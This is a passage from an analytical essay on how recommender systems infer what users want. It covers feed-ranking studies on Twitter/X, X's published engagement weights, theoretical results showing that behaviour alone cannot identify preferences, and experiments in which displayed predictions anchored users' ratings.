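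The survey may also have changed what people thought. Someone who has just rated a post for anger and hostility is likely to judge it more severely than someone scrolling past it. Participants answered the same questions about both lists, so the questions alone could not have created a difference between the lists, but they could have enlarged one because the ranked list had more angry posts. Whether this makes the answers less accurate depends on which kind of preference we want to measure. Someone who stops to think is closer to an endorsed preference than someone scrolling, but a few seconds on the eighteenth post of a paid survey is far from calm deliberation with full information. If people construct preferences when asked, as Slovic argued, they may have had no settled opinion beforehand.

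The study looked at the top ten posts in each timeline at a single moment. Its results hold when the researchers count only the first five, so the cut-off at ten matters little. The lack of follow-up matters more, because a reader who turns down posts about a war today might feel badly informed after a month without them. The ranking also partly shapes the baseline list of newest posts, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. This probably makes the two lists more alike, and the measured differences smaller, than they would otherwise be.

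The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%), and all were willing to install an unfamiliar browser extension for $10. Because the study compares each person's two timelines, an unusual sample can change the size of the difference between them but cannot create one. About 77% of participants leaned left, and for them the ranking doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts they saw, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning posts stayed at 21%. So the dislike of ranked political posts might well be weaker in a more politically balanced group.

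The audit also did not record what its participants clicked on. It compared their answers with a feed that Twitter had built from predictions of engagement, so it could not detect when someone engaged with a post and then rejected it in their answers. The question was also ambiguous, since "tweets like" this one could mean tweets with a similar author, subject or tone.

### People who arrange a feed themselves

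Kim and colleagues compared what people engaged with and what the same people said they wanted, though in only 20 participants, aged 19 to 24. Participants first spent one minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap if someone had engaged with a low-quality post but given that kind one coin or none. This definition is broad, because an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone could give a post close to an equal share and still be counted as having a gap.

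Only participants who showed a gap went on to interviews. Each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged 15 real Facebook posts into a feed for that user. These feeds differed more from a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put reliable sources near the top. They also mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, which seems to contradict the worry that stated preferences lead to one-sided feeds.

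I would not lean on that comparison.

 

The researchers had included both sides in the 15 posts, and participants were choosing for a fictional user. That removes some of the pressure to look good, but people may choose a healthier mix of posts for someone else than they would for themselves.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked posts from people's own feeds by the values the posts expressed. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum. This is the usual ranking formula with values in place of predicted clicks. If a user gives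 caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on wealth gets a total of 3.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both drawn from about 270 posts in their own X feed. One was in X's order and the other was ranked by a value they held strongly. Asked which feed had more content reflecting that value, they picked the right one 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They always recognised a feed ranked by preservation of nature but did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted, and the feeds became harder to recognise as people combined more values. The resulting orders were almost unrelated to X's, averaging 0.06 on a scale where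 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

So people can state a value and get a feed that visibly expresses it, but the recognition test did not measure which feed they would rather read. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that what people want to see may differ from their personal values. A nurse who cares for people all day may value caring above everything and come to X for jokes about football. A system that filled her feed with compassion because of her questionnaire answers would be attributing a preference to her, much as a system that counts her clicks does.

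### Six months with a different ranking

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that, unlike these studies, shows what happens when people use a differently ranked feed in their daily lives. It involved 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension left the control group's feeds alone and applied one of five new rankings to everyone else's. Two rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, a fourth replaced them with posts that broke party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

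On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD. As part of this, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. An index of the quality of their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD.

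All these effects are small, but the rise in time on X counts against treating X's ranking as a faithful record of revealed preference. Researchers changed the ranking without trying to increase use, and people used X slightly more. Those people did not report better experiences, so the extra time is poor evidence that they liked the new feed.

The fall in reported experience came mainly from two rankings that added material from accounts people did not follow. One added news (−0.068 SD) and the other added posts that broke stereotypes (−0.064 SD). The ranking that demoted insults and outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 SD without a statistically significant fall in reported experience. This fits the answers in the 2023 audit, since people who wanted the hostile posts should have reported a worse experience when those posts were demoted. It does not test those answers directly, because the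 organisers selected the rankings for their likely benefit to society and none ranked posts by what each user said they wanted. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

### How X ranks posts now

X has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues audited, and it published the new system's code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to X's notes to the code, the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts a person follows with posts from elsewhere. A model based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, predicts how likely the person is to engage with each post in various ways. The post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions.

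The working weights became public on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article whose title says that copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as a like. X has changed the weights several times since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the release of early December 2026, lists these values among others:

| Predicted action | Points |
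|---|---|
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sending the post to a friend | 5 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The negative weights are the part of the formula closest to a stated preference. On paper, "not interested" now counts for a lot, since a 1% chance that a user will press it lowers a post's score as much as a 79% chance of a like raises it. X has steadily raised this penalty, which was 43.2 points in August.

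X mostly has to predict which posts people would reject, because few people press such buttons. Twitter's older formula had the same problem. When the company published it, about a month after the audit, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback. That weight helps only if the model correctly predicts which posts a person would reject, and participants in the audit had said no to 22% of the political posts that the ranking chose for them.

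The positive weights have the same weakness as Facebook's, because a reply between two people who follow each other earns a post 20 points whether it is friendly or hostile. X has begun to address part of this by labelling posts that appear to fish for replies. According to its documentation, predicted replies to these posts do not count, but Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported a Stanford-led study's finding that the feed treats outrage as interest.

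Musk announced another change in October. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X is developing models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. Reading a post to the end takes more commitment than liking it, and measuring this may pick out long posts that people value but never react to. It will also pick out posts that people finish because they are furious, and it gives them no way to object, as the "not interested" button does.

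## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants

X turned to reading time, Facebook to comments and YouTube to watch time because each company hoped that a better signal would show what users want. Two formal results suggest that better signals can help only up to a point, because even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Choosing among them requires an assumption about how people get from wanting something to doing it.

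### One record, three explanations

Suppose a man watches short videos on his phone until 2 a.m. every night. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why the app's log alone is not enough to work out what he wants.

They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The result is the policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

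p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to infer both p and R. At least three pairs fit the man's nights.

| Explanation | Rewards before 2 a.m. | Rewards after 2 a.m. | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Video 1, sleep 0 | Video 0, sleep 1 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Perverse | Video −1, sleep 0 | Video 0, sleep −1 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Impulsive | Video 0, sleep 1 | Video 0, sleep 1 | Takes the next video until he can't stay awake, at 2 a.m. |

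Three explanations fit the same behaviour, a man watching videos late into the night. He may be rational and love the videos, perverse and watch videos he hates, or impulsive and wish he had been asleep since eleven. A designer who wanted to serve him would keep showing him videos in the first case and help him stop in the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever reward function it receives. The man's log is therefore consistent even with his wanting to learn Portuguese more than anything else.

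A longer log would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the man would do in every possible situation. Suppose the app switches off autoplay at midnight as a test, and he puts the phone down and sleeps. This fits the rational explanation as well as the impulsive one that most people would favour, because a reward function can give different numbers to the same action in different situations. A rational man could value videos that start by themselves and value sleep when they don't. Statisticians would say that his preferences are not identifiable, meaning that the data could not single out one answer even in principle.

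*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the result, compares choosing between preferences that fit the same behaviour to choosing between general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory. But a recommender also acts on the preferences it attributes, so the choice matters a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system with no knowledge of the reward function cannot even play safe, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

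### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse man, however far-fetched he seems. Scientists routinely rely on this preference, and it usually gets around proofs of this kind.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour can be combined to generate that behaviour, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three rather silly explanations come very close to that minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of what he does:

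- He wants nothing, and his planner is just a list of what he does.
- He gets a reward of 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, and he takes the highest reward.
- He gets −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and he takes the lowest reward.

The explanation with a reward of 1 is a strict version of revealed preference, since it assumes that he wants whatever he does. A system that treats engagement as preference makes nearly the same assumption. The simplicity of this assumption is no evidence that it is true of him, because the explanation that he hates everything he does is about as simple.

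A realistic explanation would have to be longer, because it would need to specify which biases a person has and how strong each is in each kind of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

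Even if an observer somehow found the right explanation, simplicity would not protect it from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a program predicts a person's behaviour from what they want and how they act on it. Reversing both takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length and leave its predictions unchanged. So the most accurate account of what someone wants always has an alternative, about equally simple, that fits the same behaviour but says they want the reverse.

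The proofs depend on using a programming language in which steps like "reverse the sign" are short. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would have to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer than the silly ones. They support this with informal arguments, such as that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour.

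People nevertheless judge each other's wants every day, and they often agree. A friend who heard about the man's nights would probably say that he needs an alarm to remind him to go to bed. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that these do not come from observation alone. The friend assumes that people generally want to sleep and easily lose track of time. These assumptions may well be right, but a designer who wants a system to reason like the friend has to supply them, because the system cannot learn them from logs alone, however many it collects.

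Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite wants lead to the same move, but she bases it on the cards in one case and on Bob's play in the other. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to find out which she was doing. With a human Alice, they would have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and working that out would also require assumptions.

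### A well-meaning feed with the wrong model

In the work that compared platforms to a host refilling a bowl of chips, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people go wrong in one particular way and work out the consequences. They model a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness, so any harm in the model comes from misreading people rather than from the pursuit of profit.

The model divides the user into two selves. System 1, the impulsive self, keeps scrolling whenever an item hooks it. System 2, the forward-looking self, decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when System 1 is not hooked. The model suits feeds in which a swipe brings up the next item. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a typical user of one of China's largest short-video platforms goes through about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least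 five seconds, and spends about 1.8 hours on the app.

Four quantities describe a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to System 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks System 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness". (It has nothing to do with the planner p above.)

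A session has two stretches. In the first, System 2 is enjoying itself. If there is a one-in-five chance after each item that it has had enough, this stretch lasts five items on average, and in general it lasts 1/(1 − q). Each item brings a net value of v̄ − W. In the second stretch System 2 has had enough, but System 1 keeps getting hooked. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. The expected value U and length L of a session are therefore

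U = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 knows roughly how its sessions tend to go and returns to the app only if U is positive. The platform observes L but not U. The next table shows what can go wrong when an item is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length L | Value U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
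| Holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these feeds have sessions of ten items, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. A platform that looked only at session length would rate them equally, and would rate both as twice as good as the starting point.

In the formulas, more engagement means less value when only p rises. The session length L then grows at a rate of 1/(1 − p)², while the value U falls at W times that rate, because the longer session only takes up more of the user's time. A platform that kept raising p alone would lengthen sessions until U dropped below zero, at which point the user would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

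Moreish items may also be better ones, though, and a gripping documentary can be both. Suppose that v̄ rises by an amount a for each unit of p. Making the feed more moreish then helps the user as long as

a/(1 − q) > W/(1 − p)²

With q at 0.8 and both a and W at 1, this holds until p reaches about 0.55. Engagement and value rise together up to that point, then value falls while sessions keep getting longer. An experiment that found longer sessions would therefore not show whether p was above or below this threshold.

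Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, the most engaging content is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is of about equal value.

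The model counts only System 2's wants and treats people's tastes as fixed, although a feed may change them. Still, it can produce a bad feed without greed or perverse planners if users sometimes keep watching after they would rather have stopped.

### From predicting behaviour to inferring wants

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), a later paper with Jens Ludwig, applies the argument well beyond feeds. An inversion problem arises when a system's goal concerns a state of mind that the data do not measure, so someone has to infer it from behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine crew knows how long a sound takes to return, but needs physics to convert that time into a distance, since the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Data on behaviour are harder to use properly because a click already looks like a preference, so no such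 theory seems necessary.

The paper's main evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and ranked posts by Black users' white friends lower than posts by their Black friends. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. When the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users valued the two groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same bias, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results support the view that the feed had learned from habits its users would not defend, though people may also be reluctant to admit to a researcher that they prefer their own group.

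*The Inversion Problem* proposes that platforms compare more automatic behaviours, such as clicking on an article, with more deliberate ones, such as reading it to the end. If many people click on a kind of article but few finish it, the platform has reason to distrust the clicks. It could then give more weight to the more deliberate behaviour, which would reduce the bias but not remove it. Logs don't record what people would choose with full deliberation, so to estimate that, the platform would need a mathematical model of how bias changes as choices become less automatic. Psychologists can usually say which direction an effect runs, but rarely how large it is.

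Platforms could also survey a small number of users and extrapolate to the rest, as Meta does for Reels, to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction in each group. If 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't, a "smart pantry" that orders food automatically could treat the two groups differently without surveying everyone.

Behaviour can still partly reveal what a person wants. Search engines once treated clicks as a direct measure of preference, although people click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and engineers built a correction into the ranking. They could do this without knowing everything about what searchers wanted because they had a fairly exact theory of this one bias.

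### Losing value without losing self-control

Maximising engagement can leave people worse off even if they never act against their own wishes. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who always picks the available option she likes best. The platform shows her two items at a time, and she takes one or neither. Popular items have about the same value to everyone, while niche items have high value to a small share of users and negative value to the rest.

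The platform measures engagement by how often people take an item. In the paper's main example, a user offered two popular items takes one 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to 76% for someone who dislikes the niche. When fans of the niche are rare enough, the platform therefore maximises engagement by never showing niche items to anyone. The fans keep choosing popular items, so their record looks like everyone else's.

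Besbes and colleagues compare this with a mixed policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and stops showing niche items once a user's choices suggest that she is not a fan. If the platform weights results in the next round at 99% of those in the current one, the mixed policy loses 0.12% of engagement and raises average value to users by 53%. If the platform counts only the current round, the policy loses 10.6% of engagement and raises average value by 29%.

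The 53% figure is an average over all users in a limiting case where fans become extremely rare and the niche becomes extremely valuable to them. Nearly everyone else is slightly worse off while the platform learns that they aren't fans. In simulations with other distributions of taste, where the platform knew less in advance, gains were also large and little engagement was lost, but only when strong niche tastes were uncommon enough. Besbes and colleagues acknowledge that they left out users who tire of things and users with inconsistent preferences.

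Despite these limits, the point about missing data still holds. A choice shows which option someone preferred but not by how much, and nothing about options that never appeared. Unlike the man with his late-night videos, the niche fan would reveal her taste as soon as the platform offered her something that matched it.

### When a click is also a message

All of these models treat behaviour as a reaction to the item on the screen. But people know that recommenders learn from them, and some change their behaviour because of it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a naive user, who does what is best for her at the moment, from a strategic user, who also considers what the system will show her next. A strategic user's response to a song therefore depends on how she thinks the algorithm works as well as on the song itself.

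They tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Everyone listened to two five-minute sessions of songs. Before the second session, some participants were told that the algorithm would pay more attention to their likes and dislikes, others were told that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and a third group was told nothing new. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

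Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those who believed that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. These two groups differed on almost every measure of behaviour. Participants were apparently trying to get better recommendations.

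Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, because expecting recommendations was enough to change behaviour too. Their account fits less well with how participants responded to information about the algorithm. If people respond to this information only to improve their own recommendations, participants who expected none should have ignored it, but the experiment found no significant difference between their response and that of participants who expected recommendations. Those who expected none may have been acting out of habit, or they may have wanted the researchers to get their tastes right even with nothing to gain.

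Nearly half of the participants said they try to steer recommenders in everyday life. Some browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore things they like for fear of being shown too many. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people. Most steered their own recommendations, and 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided something to influence what other people would see.

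*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behaviour by users, if it existed at all, would be "relatively limited". The experiment shows that it exists. But a five-minute session with explicit information about the algorithm is a favourable setting for strategic behaviour, so it remains unknown how much behaviour on real platforms is strategic.

Steering creates an everyday version of the reversed signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Someone who skips a song she loves, to avoid a month of imitations, produces the same record as someone who skips it because she can't stand it. A like may mean "I enjoyed this" or "send me more by this musician, though this one was dull". To interpret a skip or a like, a platform has to know what the user believes about its algorithm, and those beliefs vary. *PILOT* (2025) notes that some people don't realise that an algorithm selects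 their feed, while others have folk theories about how it works. The same person may also behave differently once the algorithm changes, so data gathered under the old one can mislead the designers of the new one.

### The cost of teaching an algorithm

Steering a recommender takes effort, especially for people whose impulses conflict with what they want it to show them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead such a person has to think. In his model, a user's deliberate System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive System 1 decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, and it infers what kind of user she is from the items she accepts.

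One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she would listen to the singer for 20 minutes and to calm music for 10. If she always accepts both, an algorithm that maximises listening time will offer her the singer. Calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm only if she refuses the singer more than half the time, and each refusal means missing songs she enjoys.

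When most other users prefer the tempting item, the algorithm offers it by default, and she has to refuse it to show that she is different. This is worth doing only if she looks ahead by more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

interactions, where r(b) is her reward from the item she would rather have and r(a) is her reward from the tempting one. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, the answer is five. She gives up 8 now, gains 2 on each later occasion, and breaks even after four of them. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look 20 interactions ahead.

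Someone who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time. The algorithm in the model learns only from what users accept, so it cannot distinguish her from someone who really prefers the singer at work. The people who find it hardest to resist an impulse therefore have the most misleading records and are also the least able to correct them.

A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. With a nuisance worth 1, the horizon in the example falls from five interactions to three and a half. The nuisance is useful because someone happy with the singer would have no reason to put up with it. However, Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm understands their strategies perfectly, whereas real users can't be sure that pressing the button will do anything.

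### What further evidence can add

Designers can try to model people's mistakes, often by assuming that people usually choose what is best for them but make random slips. A system built on this assumption can discount the odd bad choice, but it treats a repeated mistake as a preference. It would infer that the man who watches videos until 2 a.m. every night prefers them to sleep.

Other researchers assume particular errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that estimates a person's short-sightedness together with their preferences. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine infer people's beliefs about how the world works from what they do, which allows for someone who acts on a false belief while pursuing a sensible goal. The man, for example, may think every night that he can get by on five hours' sleep. Each of these models can reach one answer because it excludes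 most of the alternatives in advance. If it has excluded the right one, more data will only make the system more confident in a wrong answer.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, self-reports supply the information that session length leaves out. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted five items and watched nine, the four extra items imply that p is 0.8. Or it could ask how satisfied people were after each session. The hook is stronger than the interest if satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and weaker if satisfaction keeps rising. The survey of Twitter users found a broadly similar gap, since the ranking gave people political posts that they said they wanted less.

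Answering a question is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it in principle. A person who always acted against their own preferences could lie in every survey. To use the answers, a platform has to assume that people know roughly what they want and are willing to say so. This is a much weaker assumption than that everything people do reflects what they want, but it fails when people construct their preferences as they answer.

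Return visits give evidence of what users want without anyone having to ask them. In the two-system model, only System 2 decides whether to open the app, so each visit reflects a considered judgement that the app is worth using. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing session length with the number of people who come back. If sessions get longer while fewer people return, the feed has probably become harder to stop using and less valuable.

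But a return shows only that a session is worth more than nothing. In the table above, the user would come back to the feed worth 1 as reliably as to the feed worth 10. Platforms can learn a little more because people have different things to do with their time, and those with the best alternatives will leave first. All of this assumes that people open the app deliberately, but someone who follows a friend's link to a video hasn't made that decision.

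Kleinberg and colleagues also propose looking at what people do when the feed pauses. A suggested break gives people a chance to decide using System 2. It should make little difference to someone who still wants to watch, but someone who was watching only on impulse will often leave. If the man with the late-night videos put his phone down at every midnight break, the app's designers would have good reason to think he wanted to sleep, provided they assumed that people choose better after a pause.

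## Experiments that told people what they prefer

Pausing a feed and asking questions afterwards are both ways to find out what a person already wants. Experimenters can also make up a preference, tell someone it is theirs, and see whether the person goes along with it. If the experimenters pick the preference at random, it carries no information about the person, so any tendency to agree with it must come from being told.

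Researchers have told people what they supposedly prefer in studies of film ratings, advertisements and choices between two texts. People often went along with what they were told, but it is less clear how often their own preferences changed to match.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

The film-rating site MovieLens shows members a prediction of how they will rate each film. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether this prediction influences the rating a member then gives. In one experiment, members re-rated films, and some of the predictions they saw were one point above or below their earlier rating. Members gave the same rating again about 60% of the time, according to lecture notes from the University of Michigan, and more often when the prediction was accurate. When the prediction was false, their ratings tended to move towards it. Some members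 changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*.

In another experiment, members rated films they had not rated before. Some saw predicted ratings that the researchers had skewed up or down, while a control group saw only accurate ones. On average, members' ratings again moved towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was skewed. This happened even though members could tell that something was wrong with the skewed predictions and were less satisfied with the system.

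These members had seen the films before the study, so they were rating from memory. Someone who can't recall whether she found a film good or very good might sensibly treat the site's figure as a reminder. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), removed this possibility by asking people to rate things they had only just seen. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted their rating, and gave each person a figure of either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. They had actually assigned these figures at random. The table gives the average ratings.

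| Prediction | Shown before the episode | Shown after the episode | Shown before, from a system "in its early stages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

A control group that saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. People who saw the high prediction before watching rated it 0.70 points higher than people who saw the low one. When the prediction came after the episode, the gap was 0.55 points, which is not significantly different from 0.70. A prediction shown after the episode cannot have changed how much people enjoyed watching it, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it probably acts when people are forming their answer. If so, the experiment shows that predictions influence what people report, but not that they change how much people enjoy the episode. This distinction is less reassuring if people construct their preferences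 when asked, as Slovic thinks, because influencing the answer could then also influence the preference.

Participants who were told that the system was still in development differed by only 0.25 points, which could be chance. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal version of the work, concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, so people are not simply drawn to any number they have just read. But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between 0.70 and 0.25 could also be chance.

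Their second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 people watched a programme that was new to them. Some saw the recommender's real prediction of their rating, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and some saw none. People who saw the raised figure rated the programme 0.40 points above the real prediction on average, and those who saw the lowered figure rated it 0.12 points below. Showing the real prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

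In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had altered by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of alteration. Some people followed the predictions closely, while others apparently ignored them.

### Errors that look like accuracy

Designers usually check a recommender's predictions against the ratings that people later give. If those ratings have moved towards the predictions, the check flatters the system. Suppose a woman would rate a joke 3 if she saw no prediction, and the system wrongly predicts 4. If she responds as the average participant did, her rating will be

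r = u + 0.35(s − u)

where u is the rating she would have given unaided and s is the prediction she sees. She gives the joke 3.35. The system was wrong by a full point, but its engineers record an error of 0.65.

Her rating of 3.35 then becomes part of the system's training data. Recommenders rarely collect a second rating of the same item from the same person. They use her rating to predict how she will rate other items, and how people with similar ratings will rate this one. Those people then see a prediction that contains part of the original mistake, and their ratings move towards it too. If the system used her rating only to predict how she would rate the same joke again, the mistake would soon fade, because a prediction of 3.35 would lead to a rating of about 3.12, and the next rating would be even closer to 3.

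Adomavicius and colleagues add that two people who give the same rating after seeing different predictions may not have the same taste, although the system will treat them as alike. They leave open how far a long run of false predictions could sway someone.

A site could measure how much its predictions influence ratings by hiding them from a random share of members while they rate, then comparing those members' ratings with everyone else's. The MovieLens researchers recommended designing the page so that people can rate without paying attention to the prediction. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later investigated displays meant to reduce the prediction's influence (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, 2019).

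### Mentioning a film and recommending it

A shift of a third of a point may matter in practice, because predictions also seem to affect what people would spend. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk on later studies, describes recommendations that influenced how much participants would pay for an item.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied what more than 1,000 MovieLens members watched over six months. For each member, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site ranked highest for that person into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It never recommended films in the second, but periodic surveys asked the member how good she expected some of them to be, which at least brought them to mind. The third group was the control. Members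 watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films that only the surveys mentioned, and 3.0% of the films in the recommended group.

So most of the effect did not come from merely mentioning a film. Because the films the site could recommend were chosen at random, the figures also imply that about three in five viewings of films in the recommended group would not have happened in those six months without the recommendations. In a viewing log, all the viewings would count equally as signs of the member's taste.

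This influence may well have been good for the members. The predictions were genuine, and MovieLens is a non-commercial site. When members were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They also opened the details page of recommended films much more often, so some of them were finding their own reasons to watch. Timing may explain part of the effect, since a recommended film could appear just when the member was looking for something to watch, and a survey question probably didn't.

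### Advertisements as labels

Unlike a predicted rating for one film, an advertisement can imply something about the whole person. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four experiments on how people respond when they believe an advertiser chose an ad by studying their behaviour.

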